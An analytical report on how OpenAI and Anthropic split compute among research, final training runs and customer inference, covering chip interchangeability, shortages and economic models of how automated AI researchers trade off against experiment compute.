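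Epoch AI doubts the 10,000-fold figure because the charts have few points and no numbers on their compute axes. It also cites a much smaller experiment in which a better reinforcement learning algorithm improved scores more than twice as fast as a common one. Doubling the rate in Ord's comparison would make α and β equal and restore the even split. Both estimates therefore stay within Epoch AI's original range, but there is too little evidence to choose between them.

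Training also continues to reduce the cost of inference for a given task. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability falls roughly five- to tenfold a year, partly because developers train small models on the reasoning of larger ones. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to solve 27 percent of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics questions. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million tokens for the same score, at roughly a third of the cost. Developers were evidently still finding ways to save inference, although Epoch AI warns that small models may do better on tests than in real use.

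*Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) provides experimental support for the trade-off in models that make many attempts at a problem. The researchers fitted formulas to 106 models of different sizes and amounts of training, then gave each model the same inference budget, so smaller models could make more attempts. The best model was much smaller, and trained on far more text, than the usual rule for training alone recommends. The advantage persisted after fine-tuning on example answers.

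However, all the models had fewer than a billion parameters. An attempt also counted as successful if any of the answers was right, which helps a user only if something can identify the right answer. Roberts and colleagues set the training and inference budgets separately. They found how to use each budget well but did not study how large one should be relative to the other.

### Amodei's argument for a stable share

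Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a different explanation in a February 2026 interview, published as Patel's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He argued that a developer that used all its compute for training would have no revenue, so it could not raise money or buy more compute the next year. If it stopped training new models, it would fall behind and lose its customers. Each company should therefore settle somewhere in between, and Amodei used 50 percent as a simplified figure.

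Patel objected that a developer expecting rapid progress should devote more than half of its compute to research. Amodei replied that the returns are logarithmic, so each doubling of research compute yields roughly the same improvement. If a developer with $100 billion of compute raised research's share from 50 to 70 percent, the extra $20 billion would increase research compute by only 40 percent, or about half a doubling. The developer might get more from spending that money on serving customers or hiring stronger engineers.

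Logarithmic returns alone would not keep the share stable. If each doubling of research compute were always worth $10 billion and each unit of inference always earned the same profit, research would receive a fixed amount, and its share would shrink as the fleet grew. For the share to hold steady, a better model must become more valuable as the business grows. This is plausible, because the improvement applies to more sales. A simple version makes revenue proportional to I × R^k, where k measures how strongly research raises the revenue from each unit of inference. The best share for research is then:

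R ÷ (R + I) = k ÷ (1 + k)

The share is the same for a fleet of any size, but it is half only if k = 1, that is, if doubling research compute doubles the revenue from each unit of inference. Epoch AI's formula has the same mathematical form, but its exponents describe ways to save compute, while k describes how much more customers will pay for a better model. Amodei's account therefore covers experiments as well as final training runs, but he gave no measurement that could be used to calculate the share. He said that 50 percent was not exactly Anthropic's target and that the share would probably vary.

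He also said that demand determines the actual division, because a developer must order compute before it knows how much customers will want. If demand is lower than expected, research gets more of the compute and the company loses money. If demand is higher, research gets less and profits rise. In his example, a company pays $100 billion for compute and uses half of it to earn $150 billion from customers, which leaves $50 billion before other costs. More generally, revenue exceeds the compute bill whenever research's share of the compute is smaller than the gross margin on inference.

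Anthropic's 2026 results satisfy this condition with a very different division. By Forlini's figures, second-quarter revenue was about twice the compute bill, compared with 1.5 times in Amodei's example. Yet research's share was about 73 percent in the first half of the year, up from 2025 but still below the reported margin of 85 percent. So either the target is not close to half, or it varies considerably with the value of research and inference.

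### Whether OpenAI's even split is evidence

Epoch AI's formula concerns the training of the models that customers use, so OpenAI's near-even division of compute in 2025 does not directly test it, even though the division appears to confirm both accounts. If OpenAI's final training runs had again cost about $0.5 billion, its $8.4 billion of inference would have cost roughly 17 times as much, well outside the range that Epoch AI expected. The ratio would be within a factor of ten only if final runs cost at least $0.84 billion or so.

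The even split also depends on OpenAI's decision to offer a free product. Without the roughly $4 billion of inference for free users, research would have received about 65 percent of the total. Free users may be worth the cost as future subscribers or as an audience for advertising, but neither reason explains why serving them makes the split so close to even.

Amodei's account is harder to contradict because it allows almost any share between the extremes and accepts that companies can miss their targets when they misjudge demand. OpenAI's research share was 71 percent in 2024, so a single year at 49 percent could be a stable level, a temporary effect of unexpected demand or part of a continuing decline. The division OpenAI planned when it ordered its chips for 2025 would be more informative than the actual one, because it would show the company's target before customer demand changed the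 result.

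## Whether chips can be moved between research and products

Customer inference crowds out research when it leaves research with less compute than it would otherwise have had. How quickly this can happen depends on whether the same chips can do both jobs. A surge in customer demand can stop experiments within hours if the developer runs both on one shared fleet. If the fleets are separate, research and customer service compete only for money, when the developer decides which chips to order next. The spending figures for OpenAI and Anthropic look much the same in either case.

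The chips are largely interchangeable. Anthropic said in May 2026 that it trains and runs its Claude models on Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and Nvidia's graphics processors. According to the episode description of Invest Like the Best's *Krishna Rao* (2026), a podcast interview with Anthropic's chief financial officer, the company uses the three kinds interchangeably. This flexibility was expensive because each kind of chip needs its own low-level software. Forlini, citing Anthropic's prospectus, reports that the system for assigning jobs to chips took years of significant investment.

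### Networks, memory and location

A large pretraining run spreads one model over thousands of chips, which have to exchange results at every step before any can start the next. The chips need very fast connections, so they usually sit close together. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in a spring 2026 interview transcribed by Versolexis that training on a massive scale is impossible without concentrating compute on one problem.

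Customer inference can run on much smaller groups of chips. A copy of a small model may fit on one chip, while a copy of a large one may need eight or more (Zhu, 2026, *Spot Markets for AI Inference*). Each copy works independently, so a developer can spread copies across many data centers. Serving depends more on memory, because the chips have to store and reread both the model's weights and the key-value cache, which holds intermediate results for each conversation in progress.

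Developers can therefore move chips from training to customer service more easily than the reverse. They can serve customers from a training cluster, but they cannot do a large pretraining run on serving chips spread across a dozen cities. They can still use those chips for other research, such as generating synthetic data, testing models and running small experiments. Final training runs use a minority of research compute, so much of the remainder could in principle run on serving chips. The exceptions are large scaling tests and the training of full-size models that the developer never releases.

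Reinforcement learning falls in between. *ROSE* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and Alibaba, reports that many companies keep the chips that update the model and the chips that produce its attempts at tasks together on fast links. The serving chips may be in another data center, over a link that carries only 10 to 200 gigabits a second. After each update, the developer has to copy the new weights to every chip that produces attempts. The researchers found that copying a model to serving chips took up to 145 seconds, even over a 400-gigabit link. They cut this to 20 seconds or less over a 20-gigabit link by sending only the weights that had changed, fewer than 5 percent of the total.

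Some customers also restrict where the chips that serve them can be. Anthropic says businesses in regulated industries such as finance and health care increasingly need computing in their own region, so it is adding inference capacity in Asia and Europe. Those chips could run small research jobs at night, but they are far from the main training clusters.

Customers also expect an answer at once, so a developer has to keep some serving capacity free for sudden bursts. *Optimal Scheduling of Multi-Site AI Data Centers in Day-Ahead Markets* (2026) assumes that serving chips run at no more than 80 percent of capacity, so work that would fully occupy 1,000 chips needs 1,250. To answer quickly, a chip must also handle fewer requests at a time, which lowers its total output. The same chip therefore produces more tokens when it generates synthetic data, which is less urgent, than when it serves customers.

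### Contracts and chips that the developer does not control

A developer cannot quickly fix a shortage by ordering more chips. Brockman said that OpenAI has to commit to purchases 18 to 24 months before delivery, and sometimes earlier. Anthropic's contracts last from one to 20 years, according to Forlini. When demand exceeds the forecast, the developer must limit service to customers, take chips from research or rent more at short notice.

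Anthropic has relied heavily on renting. According to Cape Fear Advisors, the company buys short-term compute when demand exceeds its long-term capacity. The $5 billion of short-term compute reported for the third quarter of 2026 was about half of that quarter's compute bill, if Anthropic used it all in that period. Short-term rental lets a developer pay more instead of taking chips from research, but only while another company, such as SpaceX, has chips to spare. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its cloud suppliers could put their own needs first.

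The chips that cloud providers use to serve a developer's models to their own customers may also be unavailable for research. If sales through the providers need as much compute per dollar as direct sales, this capacity rose from roughly 10 percent of Anthropic's compute in 2025, as estimated by Epoch AI, to about 13 percent in the first half of 2026. A rise in these sales would not take chips from a running experiment, but it would still use Anthropic's money.

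### Research in the quiet hours

Customer demand follows the working day. Zhu reports that on one public marketplace for inference, token use in the busiest hour was 2.6 times that in the quietest. A fleet just large enough for the busiest hour would run at 69 percent of capacity on average, or 63 percent with a 10 percent safety margin. On average over the day, 31 to 37 percent of its capacity would be free for other work, but none would be free in the busiest hour.

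The larger a developer's customer business, the more its research could gain from this idle capacity. OpenAI spent roughly as much on customer inference as on research in 2025, so filling every idle hour would have increased its research compute by 33 to 39 percent. For Anthropic in the first half of 2026, the increase would have been only 11 to 14 percent, because customers used a much smaller share of its compute. These are upper limits, because a developer must keep some capacity for bursts of demand, may already use some of the idle hours, and may have customers who are spread more evenly around the world than the marketplace's.

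Anthropic appears to move chips between training and customer service. It schedules training around peak hours to reduce costs, according to one unnamed source in Axios' *AI's compute wars* (April 2026). This presumably saves money because Anthropic needs fewer chips than it would with a separate fleet for each use, but the article does not describe the arrangement or specify which training it covers.

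Developers can also use chips that are idle at night to serve customers. Zhu notes that major providers sell inference at half price to customers who can wait up to a day, so giving the idle hours to researchers means losing some of that revenue. Anthropic has also encouraged ordinary users to shift to off-peak hours. From March 13 to 28, 2026, it doubled the amount people could use in each five-hour period, except between 8 a.m. and 2 p.m. Eastern time on weekdays (*Claude March 2026 usage promotion*, 2026). Shifting customers away from peak hours reduces the number of chips they need then, but leaves fewer free for research at other times.

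### Which research jobs can be interrupted

Synthetic data generation and model tests are easy to interrupt because they consist of many separate requests. If the developer takes back a chip, it loses at most the requests in progress and can repeat them elsewhere. Small experiments and large pretraining runs can both save their state and resume later, but a large run's chips work in step, so removing some of them stops the rest until engineers reorganize the run. Stopping the whole run every morning would leave part of a large cluster idle unless customers needed all of it. Anthropic's scheduling therefore more likely involves smaller runs and reinforcement learning than its largest pretraining runs.

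In reinforcement learning, generating attempts at tasks is the easiest part to move. It took more than 70 percent of training time in Gao and colleagues' measurements. At least three quarters of the attempts finished within the first 30 percent of the time allotted to generating them, but a few slow ones delayed the next step. Most attempts could therefore take several seconds longer without delaying training.

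Switching a whole chip back to serving customers can take tens of seconds, because the developer has to reload the serving model and restart the software. This is fast enough for a planned handover each evening but too slow for a sudden burst of requests. In one five-minute sample of real traffic, the busiest second had 4.2 times as many requests as the average second.

Gao and colleagues' system instead keeps the serving model and the research model on the same chips and gives customers priority from moment to moment. They tested it with 16 to 48 training chips and 16 to 64 serving chips. Training throughput was 1.3 to 3.3 times that of systems with a fixed set of chips, and the serving chips still met their response-time targets. The gain came largely from using otherwise idle serving capacity.

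The test models had only 8 billion and 32 billion parameters, and the method could be harder to use with larger ones. *ModelLess* (2026) notes that a second model takes up memory that the serving model needs for its key-value cache, so a large one would sharply reduce the length of conversations the chip could handle. Its own system hands over whole chips, with a delay of seconds. *DeltaServe* (2026), which fits fine-tuning into idle serving time, finds that the usual ways of dividing a chip react too slowly to changes in demand lasting less than a second. Sharing chips by the hour is therefore more practical for the largest models than sharing them by the second.

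### How OpenAI and Anthropic allocate compute

OpenAI has given its research teams quarterly computing budgets. In 2024, a team that needed more before the next review could request "flex" compute, the company's internal name for extra capacity, according to *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024). Senior executives decided whether to approve these requests.

The Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more intelligent than people, fared badly under these rules. OpenAI publicly promised the team 20 percent of the compute the company had secured by July 2023, to be used over four years. One source said the company never defined whether this meant 20 percent every year or 5 percent a year for four years. About half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received anything close to what was promised and that executives routinely refused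 its requests for more. Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, said publicly that it had sometimes struggled for compute. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024. The sources don't establish whether the chips the team was denied went to customers or to other researchers.

Executives still had the final say at OpenAI two years later. In *Senior staff departing OpenAI as firm prioritizes ChatGPT development*, a Financial Times story from early 2026, people close to the company describe researchers applying to top executives for computing "credits". Those working on anything other than language models often got none, or too few to test their ideas. Mark Chen, the company's chief research officer, helps decide which ideas get compute and has had to rank about 300 internal projects, according to the description of Core Memory's *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025).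 A low-ranked project can lose its chips to a higher-ranked one even when customer demand has not changed.

Anthropic makes these decisions more often. Invest Like the Best describes daily meetings that divide compute among model development, internal use and customers. Daily meetings let the company respond to a sudden rise in customer demand the next morning and return the chips as quickly, but they give a research team less protection from such a rise than a quarterly budget does. A summary of the same interview from Invest Like the Best (2026) reports that Anthropic gives up billions of dollars in potential inference revenue so that its own employees have enough compute, although the summary does not specify how much of that internal use is research.

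### Three shortages and who gave way

Both companies have publicly acknowledged making cuts when compute was short.

| Date | Company | What it cut | Who gave way |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | OpenAI | Research compute, new features and some image requests | Research, and to a lesser extent customers |
| March 2026 | OpenAI | The Sora video app and related services | A product |
| March to May 2026 | Anthropic | Use of Claude during weekday peak hours | Customers |

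The clearest example of a developer moving compute from research to products came in 2025, when OpenAI released an image generator in ChatGPT that attracted a million new users in under an hour. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Going Into the New Year With Some Real Loser Energy* quotes Brockman as saying in a company video that December that OpenAI decided to "take a bunch of compute from research and move it to our deployment". He called this sacrificing the future for the present. Digital Watch's *Sam Altman says GPT-4o demand overwhelmed OpenAI's GPU supply* reports that Altman had already said the company borrowed compute from research and slowed the release of other features. OpenAI also temporarily limited how many images people could make.

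Neither executive said how many chips moved or for how long. Brockman was arguing that OpenAI needed more data centers, so he had reason to stress the damage. But in both accounts research lost compute, and the word "borrow" suggests that OpenAI intended to return it.

A year later, OpenAI cut a product instead, announcing on March 24, 2026, that it would discontinue the Sora app, its website and the service through which other companies used the model. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reports that the company wanted to narrow its focus and its use of staff and computing resources. In a statement in Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026), OpenAI also mentioned growing demand for compute. The Sora research team continued but turned to simulating the physical world for robotics.

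*OpenAI cuts Sora with $1M-a-day costs to free up resources* (Tech Newsday, 2026) reports that Sora cost about $1 million a day to run and that OpenAI redirected the compute to its core models and business products. At $2 per chip-hour, $1 million a day would pay for about 21,000 H100s running all day, or a little over 1 percent of the fleet OpenAI had at the end of 2025. The saving was small, so freeing the compute that served existing users was probably not the only reason for cutting Sora. Downloads had also fallen 45 percent by January. Brockman said that Sora used a different kind of model from the GPT series, which made it hard to develop both with limited compute. OpenAI kept image generation, which shares the GPT design.

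At Anthropic, the shortage affected customers directly. In late March 2026, an employee named Thariq said on X that free, Pro and Max users would use up their five-hour allowances faster between 5 and 11 a.m. Pacific time on weekdays, though weekly limits would stay the same. PiunikaWeb (2026) reports his estimate that about 7 percent of users would reach limits they would not have reached before. Pro subscribers were the most affected, while only about 2 percent of Max 20x subscribers would notice a difference. The service was also unreliable around this time. Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth* puts its recent uptime at about 99.1 percent, or almost 80 hours of downtime a year, though outages can have causes other than a lack of chips.

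Anthropic used most of its compute for research in the first half of 2026, as Downing reported. It may have temporarily moved some compute from research to products, which a half-year average might not show, but not enough to make the limits unnecessary. On May 6, when it announced the SpaceX lease, the company lifted the peak-hour reduction for its coding product, Claude Code, on Pro and Max plans. It also doubled Claude Code's five-hour limits and credited the new compute deals for both changes.

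Anthropic took a commercial risk by capping customers' usage at peak hours, and OpenAI responded by saying it would double its own limits. But Axios reports that Amodei had signaled he would rather lose some customers in the short term than buy too much compute.

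## Automated researchers need compute to run and compute for experiments

Unlike human researchers, who need AI chips almost only for their experiments, automated researchers also need chips to run. A developer that uses automated researchers therefore has to divide its research compute, excluding final training runs, between running them and running their experiments. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) likewise notes that more compute can supply more artificial researchers, but that they would still have to run experiments and collect data.

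AI developers could have plenty of automated researchers long before they have enough compute for those researchers' experiments. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one frontier developer's present compute could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, if AI systems matched expert researchers and cost about as much to run as today's systems. Such companies now employ thousands of people. OpenAI had roughly 850,000 H100-equivalents for research at the end of 2025. That is hundreds each for a few thousand researchers, but less than one each for a million automated researchers, even before subtracting the chips they run on.

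The developer could instead run far fewer researchers and give each one more chips for experiments. Which choice is better depends on how well extra thinking can replace experiments.

### How easily labor can replace experiments

A researcher who thinks longer about which ideas to test may need ten training runs instead of thirty, but usually still has to train a model to find out whether an idea works. Economists measure this kind of trade-off with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is how much a company changes its mix of two inputs when their relative price changes.

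Suppose research labor becomes half as expensive relative to experiment compute, and a developer wants the same progress for the least money. If σ is 1, the developer doubles the labor it uses per unit of experiment compute, so labor's share of spending stays the same. If σ is 2, it quadruples that ratio, and labor's share rises. If σ is 0.5, it raises the ratio by about 41 percent, and labor's share falls. If σ is 0, research needs the two inputs in fixed proportions, so extra labor is useless without more experiment compute. Economists call two inputs substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

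The standard formula with a constant σ, applied to automated research, is:

research effort = [a(nx)^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−a)E^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here x is the compute for running automated researchers, n is the work they do per unit of that compute, and E is experiment compute. The weight on labor, a, is between 0 and 1. At σ = 1 the formula is undefined as written, so its limit, (nx)^a × E^(1−a), is used instead.

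With a fixed total of x + E, the developer gets the most research effort when the last unit of compute adds the same amount in either use. Leaving out a factor common to both, the last unit adds:

for running researchers: a × n^((σ−1)/σ) × x^(−1/σ)

for experiments: (1−a) × E^(−1/σ)

Setting these equal and solving for the ratio gives the best division:

x/E = (a/(1−a))^σ × n^(σ−1)

The direction of change depends on whether σ is above or below 1. The table below illustrates this, assuming that a = 0.5, the amount of compute is fixed, and people do none of the research.

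| σ | Researchers' share of compute, n = 1 | n = 10 | n = 100 | Growth in research effort, n = 1 to n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 24% | 9% | 3.3-fold |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 10-fold |
| 2 | 50% | 91% | 99% | about 50-fold |

When σ is 0.5, a small amount of compute soon supplies nearly all the labor the experiments can use, so the developer moves the rest of the compute to experiments. The researchers end up with about a fifth of their earlier compute but do 18 times as much work. When σ is 2, the developer replaces nearly all of its experiments with labor.

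A hundredfold rise in n is large but not far-fetched. Chan and colleagues calculate that, once AI does all of the research, even the current pace of efficiency improvements would make the automated workforce 100 times larger over months or years. The developer's fleet would probably grow in the meantime. If it quadrupled and σ were 0.5, the compute for running researchers would still fall by about a quarter, while experiment compute would rise more than sevenfold.

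### Researchers who need fewer experiments

The example assumes that progress in AI raises only n. Better algorithms may also reduce the compute that an experiment takes, and better researchers may learn more from each one. If a unit of experiment compute becomes m times as useful, the best ratio is:

x/E = (a/(1−a))^σ × (n/m)^(σ−1)

If n and m grow at the same rate, the division of compute stays the same for any value of σ, and research effort also grows at that rate. Experiments slow progress only to the extent that m grows more slowly than n.

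In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured something close to m. They gave AI models eight open-ended research tasks, such as curating training data or fine-tuning a model. The model being tested designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI system wrote the code and was kept the same in every run. Each attempt could use one H100 for up to 40 hours. They recruited 24 human experts to work under the same conditions and compared each model with the best expert attempt at each task.

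The best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, got about 2.3 times as much out of each hour of experiment compute as the experts did, with a 95 percent interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Among frontier models, this multiplier had doubled about every three months since December 2025. If m rose to 2.3 in the example with σ = 0.5 and n = 100, research effort would grow about 7-fold instead of 3.3-fold, and the researchers' share would be 13 percent instead of 9 percent.

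However, the tasks fit on a single chip and gave quick feedback, so the multiplier could be different for large training experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn also left the model's own inference out of the compute budget. At $2 an hour, 40 H100-hours cost $80, and a multiplier of 2.3 saves about $45 of that, but the model may have used more than $45 of inference. The same amount of inference would cost almost nothing compared with an experiment on thousands of chips, so using inference to reduce experiment compute should be most worthwhile for the largest experiments, provided that models design them as well as small ones.

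### What companies' past choices imply about σ

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made a first estimate of σ for frontier AI companies, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Their method relies on changes in prices. Compute became much cheaper relative to employees' pay over this period. A company that keeps its costs as low as possible responds by using more compute per employee, and the size of the response reveals σ:

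ln(experiment compute ÷ employees) = σ × ln(pay ÷ price of compute) + constant

If pay doubles relative to the price of compute, compute per employee rises by a factor of 2^σ.

Whitfill and Wu had to guess at much of their data. They took employee numbers from PitchBook, a business database that does not separate researchers from other staff. They took pay from the published accounts of DeepMind and OpenAI where these existed, and otherwise from job advertisements, salary websites and news reports. They priced compute at the rental rate for the chips each company was probably using. They had no figures for experiment compute over time, so they assumed it was always one third of training compute, which is the ratio of research to training spending in OpenAI's leaked figures for 2024.

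In the baseline analysis, the elasticity of substitution between labor and compute (σ) is 2.58, meaning that companies used about six times as much compute per employee when the price of labor doubled relative to that of compute. On this estimate, labor and compute are strong substitutes, so a developer with cheap automated researchers could make progress without running many more experiments.

Whitfill and Wu also tried a version in which progress depends on how many experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. They estimated this number by dividing experiment compute by training compute, with an allowance for extrapolating from smaller tests. If a final training run takes ten times as much compute as before, a frontier-size experiment does too. In this version, the estimate of σ is −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The economic model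 does not allow negative values, and if σ is zero, more labor would achieve nothing without more frontier-size experiments.

In both versions, companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute, but the versions differ on whether compute was getting cheaper or more expensive. The baseline version uses the price of a unit of compute, which fell relative to pay. Companies spend a growing share on an input that is getting cheaper when it can substitute for other inputs. The frontier-experiment version uses the price of a frontier-size experiment, which rose relative to pay because training runs grew faster than compute prices fell. In that case, the growing share spent on compute suggests that companies could not manage without it.

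Whitfill and Wu checked how the estimates changed with different data.

| Data | σ, baseline version | σ, frontier-experiment version |
|---|---|---|
| All companies and years | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onward | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Adjusted price of compute | 0.89 | −0.13 |

They describe the results as qualitatively similar, but a σ of 0.89 means that labor and compute are complements in the baseline version too. The adjustment counts better algorithms as a further fall in the price of compute. When the price falls more steeply, the same growth in compute per employee is a weaker response. The adjustment is reasonable because a better algorithm lets researchers learn more from the same chips. The baseline evidence that σ is above 1 is therefore fragile.

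These estimates lead to very different divisions of compute. In the example with a = 0.5 and n = 100, running researchers would take 99.9 percent of the compute at σ = 2.58, 38 percent at σ = 0.89 and 1 percent at σ = 0.

### Reasons to doubt both estimates

Whitfill and Wu do not claim to know which version is right. The baseline version has better data, but if it described research correctly, adding training compute to the regression should not change σ, and σ changes completely. They also warn that their data cover only four companies, that the growth of training runs explains much of the variation, and that the formula is a simplification. Another factor, such as a general improvement in researchers' productivity, could also have raised both pay and compute use. They tried to address this by using local wages for skilled workers to isolate changes in the price of labor, and estimated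 σ at 2.77 and 0.13 for the two versions.

The assumption that experiment compute was always a third of training compute is a more serious problem. A third is probably far too low, since Epoch AI's estimates imply that OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other research as on final training runs in 2024. This would not affect the estimate of σ if the fraction were too low by the same factor every year, but it would if the true ratio changed over time.

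The assumption weakens the frontier-experiment version most, because it means that the number of frontier-size experiments never changes. It also puts training compute on both sides of the regression. Once the regression accounts for training compute, prices can explain only the number of employees. An estimate near zero then means only that companies with similar training compute employed similar numbers of people, whatever the price of labor relative to compute. This is weak evidence that extra labor would be useless without extra experiments.

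Developers also don't have to keep making their final training runs larger. According to Whitfill and Wu, better algorithms do not increase the number of frontier-size experiments a company can run, because they improve the experiments and the frontier training run equally. But most of Anthropic's final runs in 2026 stayed under 10^26 operations even as its compute budget grew, so unless its largest runs grew as quickly as the budget, the company could run more frontier-size experiments than before.

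Chan and colleagues regard whether experiments must grow in proportion to frontier training runs as the main unresolved question about experiment compute. From the limited data available, they conclude that AI software could not drive an explosive acceleration by itself if experiments had to grow this way. Small experiments may reveal little about what works in very large models, but researchers can already make some predictions from very small models, and more research could improve these predictions.

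Past hiring may also be a poor guide to the effects of automation. Whitfill and Wu treat all labor as the same, and between 2014 and 2024 companies could add labor only by employing more people. They couldn't hire staff who worked ten times as fast or chose experiments much better than the best existing researchers. If automated researchers had these abilities, they could replace more experiments than a larger human workforce.

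Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, which Whitfill and Wu cite, argues that labor can probably replace compute more easily in AI research than economists' estimates for other fields would suggest. Even a modest difference in σ would matter. With a = 0.5 and a fixed amount of experiment compute, unlimited researchers could only double research effort if σ were 0.5, but could multiply it by about 30 if σ were 0.83. Labor and experiments are complements in both cases, but the limit at 0.83 might be too high to have much effect for years.

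AI researchers whom Forethought interviewed for *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* expected experiment compute to be a bottleneck even with abundant AI labor, but thought AI could get significantly more out of limited compute by designing experiments better, running them at smaller scales and choosing projects more carefully. Some improvements, such as better software for letting a model use tools, need no large experiments. The researchers suggested that overall progress might be 2 to 20 times as fast. These are opinions, though the researchers had experience deciding which experiments to run.

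### Measuring σ directly

Ho and Whitfill (2025) have since argued for a different approach in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. They say that the debate rests on weaker data and assumptions than most people realize, and that experiments are the best way to improve the evidence. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which Whitfill and Wu helped write, calls the pair's earlier findings inconclusive.

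Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies randomly assign different amounts of labor and experiment compute to research teams and compare the teams' progress. Varying human labor would be expensive, but companies could vary AI labor instead. Their cheapest proposal is a survey asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice as many researchers, twice as much compute, or both.

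Values of σ that imply very different futures would be hard to distinguish with the survey. If labor and experiment compute start out equal and a = 0.5, doubling labor alone raises research effort by 33 percent when σ is 0.5 and by 46 percent when σ is 2, a difference few managers could reliably detect. A tenfold increase in labor raises research effort 1.8-fold when σ is 0.5 and 4.3-fold when σ is 2, so an experiment that varied AI labor widely would be much more informative.

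### Two models of automated research

Cunningham and colleagues' model separates experiment compute from the inference that runs AI researchers, and combines both with human labor into a single measure of research effort. They assume that developers minimize costs, which implies that increasing an input by 1 percent raises research effort by 1 percent times that input's share of research spending. For example, if experiment compute accounted for 60 percent of a developer's research spending, 10 percent more of it would raise research effort by about 6 percent.

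With this rule, experiment compute can be valued without estimating σ, but the rule holds only for small changes because the shares change as researchers improve. In the example with σ = 0.5, running researchers initially takes half of the compute, and increasing that half by 10 percent raises research effort by about 5 percent. When n reaches 100, the researchers' share is 9 percent, and the same 10 percent increase raises research effort by less than 1 percent.

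Using the rule also requires knowing the shares, but Cunningham and colleagues found no public figure for the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers. The nearest evidence they cite is OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. Since no share can exceed 100 percent, it must have started at 1 percent or less, but it could now be 2 percent or 50 percent. Much of this inference also helps human researchers write code, so not all of it counts as running automated researchers. Chan and colleagues want policymakers to consider requiring companies to report how they divide research spending among people, experiments and running AI systems.

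The share also affects whether progress can accelerate without more compute or staff. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that for this to happen, each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI models into one score, must raise research effort by at least 15 percent. They estimate that each point recently raised it by about 9 percent, based on a survey of Anthropic staff that probably overstated the benefits of AI.

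In their model, the gain from one more point depends on how many extra copies of an AI researcher the improvement is worth and what share of research spending goes to running AI researchers. Older estimates imply that one point is worth about 15 to 30 percent more copies. To reach the threshold, that share would have to be about half of all research spending, including staff pay, if a point is worth 30 percent more copies, and all of it if a point is worth 15 percent. The share will probably rise while AI replaces paid staff. But if σ is below 1, further improvements in AI researchers will shift spending back towards experiments, and the share may never get that high. These figures are rough because the estimates of what a point is worth predate current models.

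*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models the same kind of acceleration but includes only the inference compute that runs automated researchers, giving no value to compute for experiments. In the model, AI can improve research by doing a larger share of the tasks or by doing more work per unit of compute (n in the formula above). Progress keeps accelerating only if both improve fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Tadepalli drew random values for the uncertain inputs 200,000 times, and both conditions held in 49 percent of the draws.

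This model does not include experiments, so the best division gives all the compute to running automated researchers. Tadepalli calls experiment compute one of the biggest potential bottlenecks and leaves it to future research, along with how to allocate compute among different uses. The 49 percent figure therefore applies to a case where researchers can always run the experiments they need.

In Tadepalli's main estimate, labor is the only research input, and each doubling of it has produced about 1.07 doublings of efficiency, just above the 1 needed for acceleration. An alternative measure from Ho and Whitfill also counts experiment compute, which has grown faster than staff. Tadepalli uses this faster growth as the upper end of the range for research inputs. At that end, each doubling of inputs has produced only 0.8 doublings of efficiency, too few for acceleration. Some of the progress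 attributed to labor in the main estimate may have come from experiments.

In Tadepalli's model, the σ of 0.61 measures how easily one research task can replace another. It also determines how easily AI labor can replace human labor while AI can do only some of the tasks. It does not measure how easily labor can replace experiments, so it does not belong in the formula for dividing compute.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, make the opposite simplification and treat experiment compute as the only input to algorithmic progress. They consider this plausible if compute limits progress more than labor does, and it simplifies their forecasts. In the formula above, their assumption corresponds to a = 0 and Tadepalli's to a = 1, so each assumption already determines how a developer should divide its compute. In *R&D compute explains much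 of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli instead multiplied labor and research compute, with exponents of 0.55 and 0.45, which makes σ equal to 1. The best division would then stay the same however productive the automated researchers became.

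## Forecasts of the future division

*AI 2027* is a scenario from April 2025 in which a leading AI company automates its own research over the course of 2027. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) estimates how this company would divide its compute, using OpenAI as the template. The scenario has two endings, and the last column of the table is for the one in which the company keeps racing its competitors.

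| Use | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Early 2027 | Late 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40% | 40% | 40% | 30% | 20% |
| Synthetic data | 20% | 20% | 20% | 27% | 22% |
| Research experiments | 4% | 5% | 6% | 14% | 35% |
| Running automated researchers | 1% | 3% | 4% | 6% | 6% |
| Customers | 33% | 30% | 28% | 20% | 13% |
| Monitoring AI systems | 2% | 2% | 2% | 3% | 4% |
| Average fleet in H100-equivalents | 250,000 | 1 million | 4 million | 7 million | 15 million |

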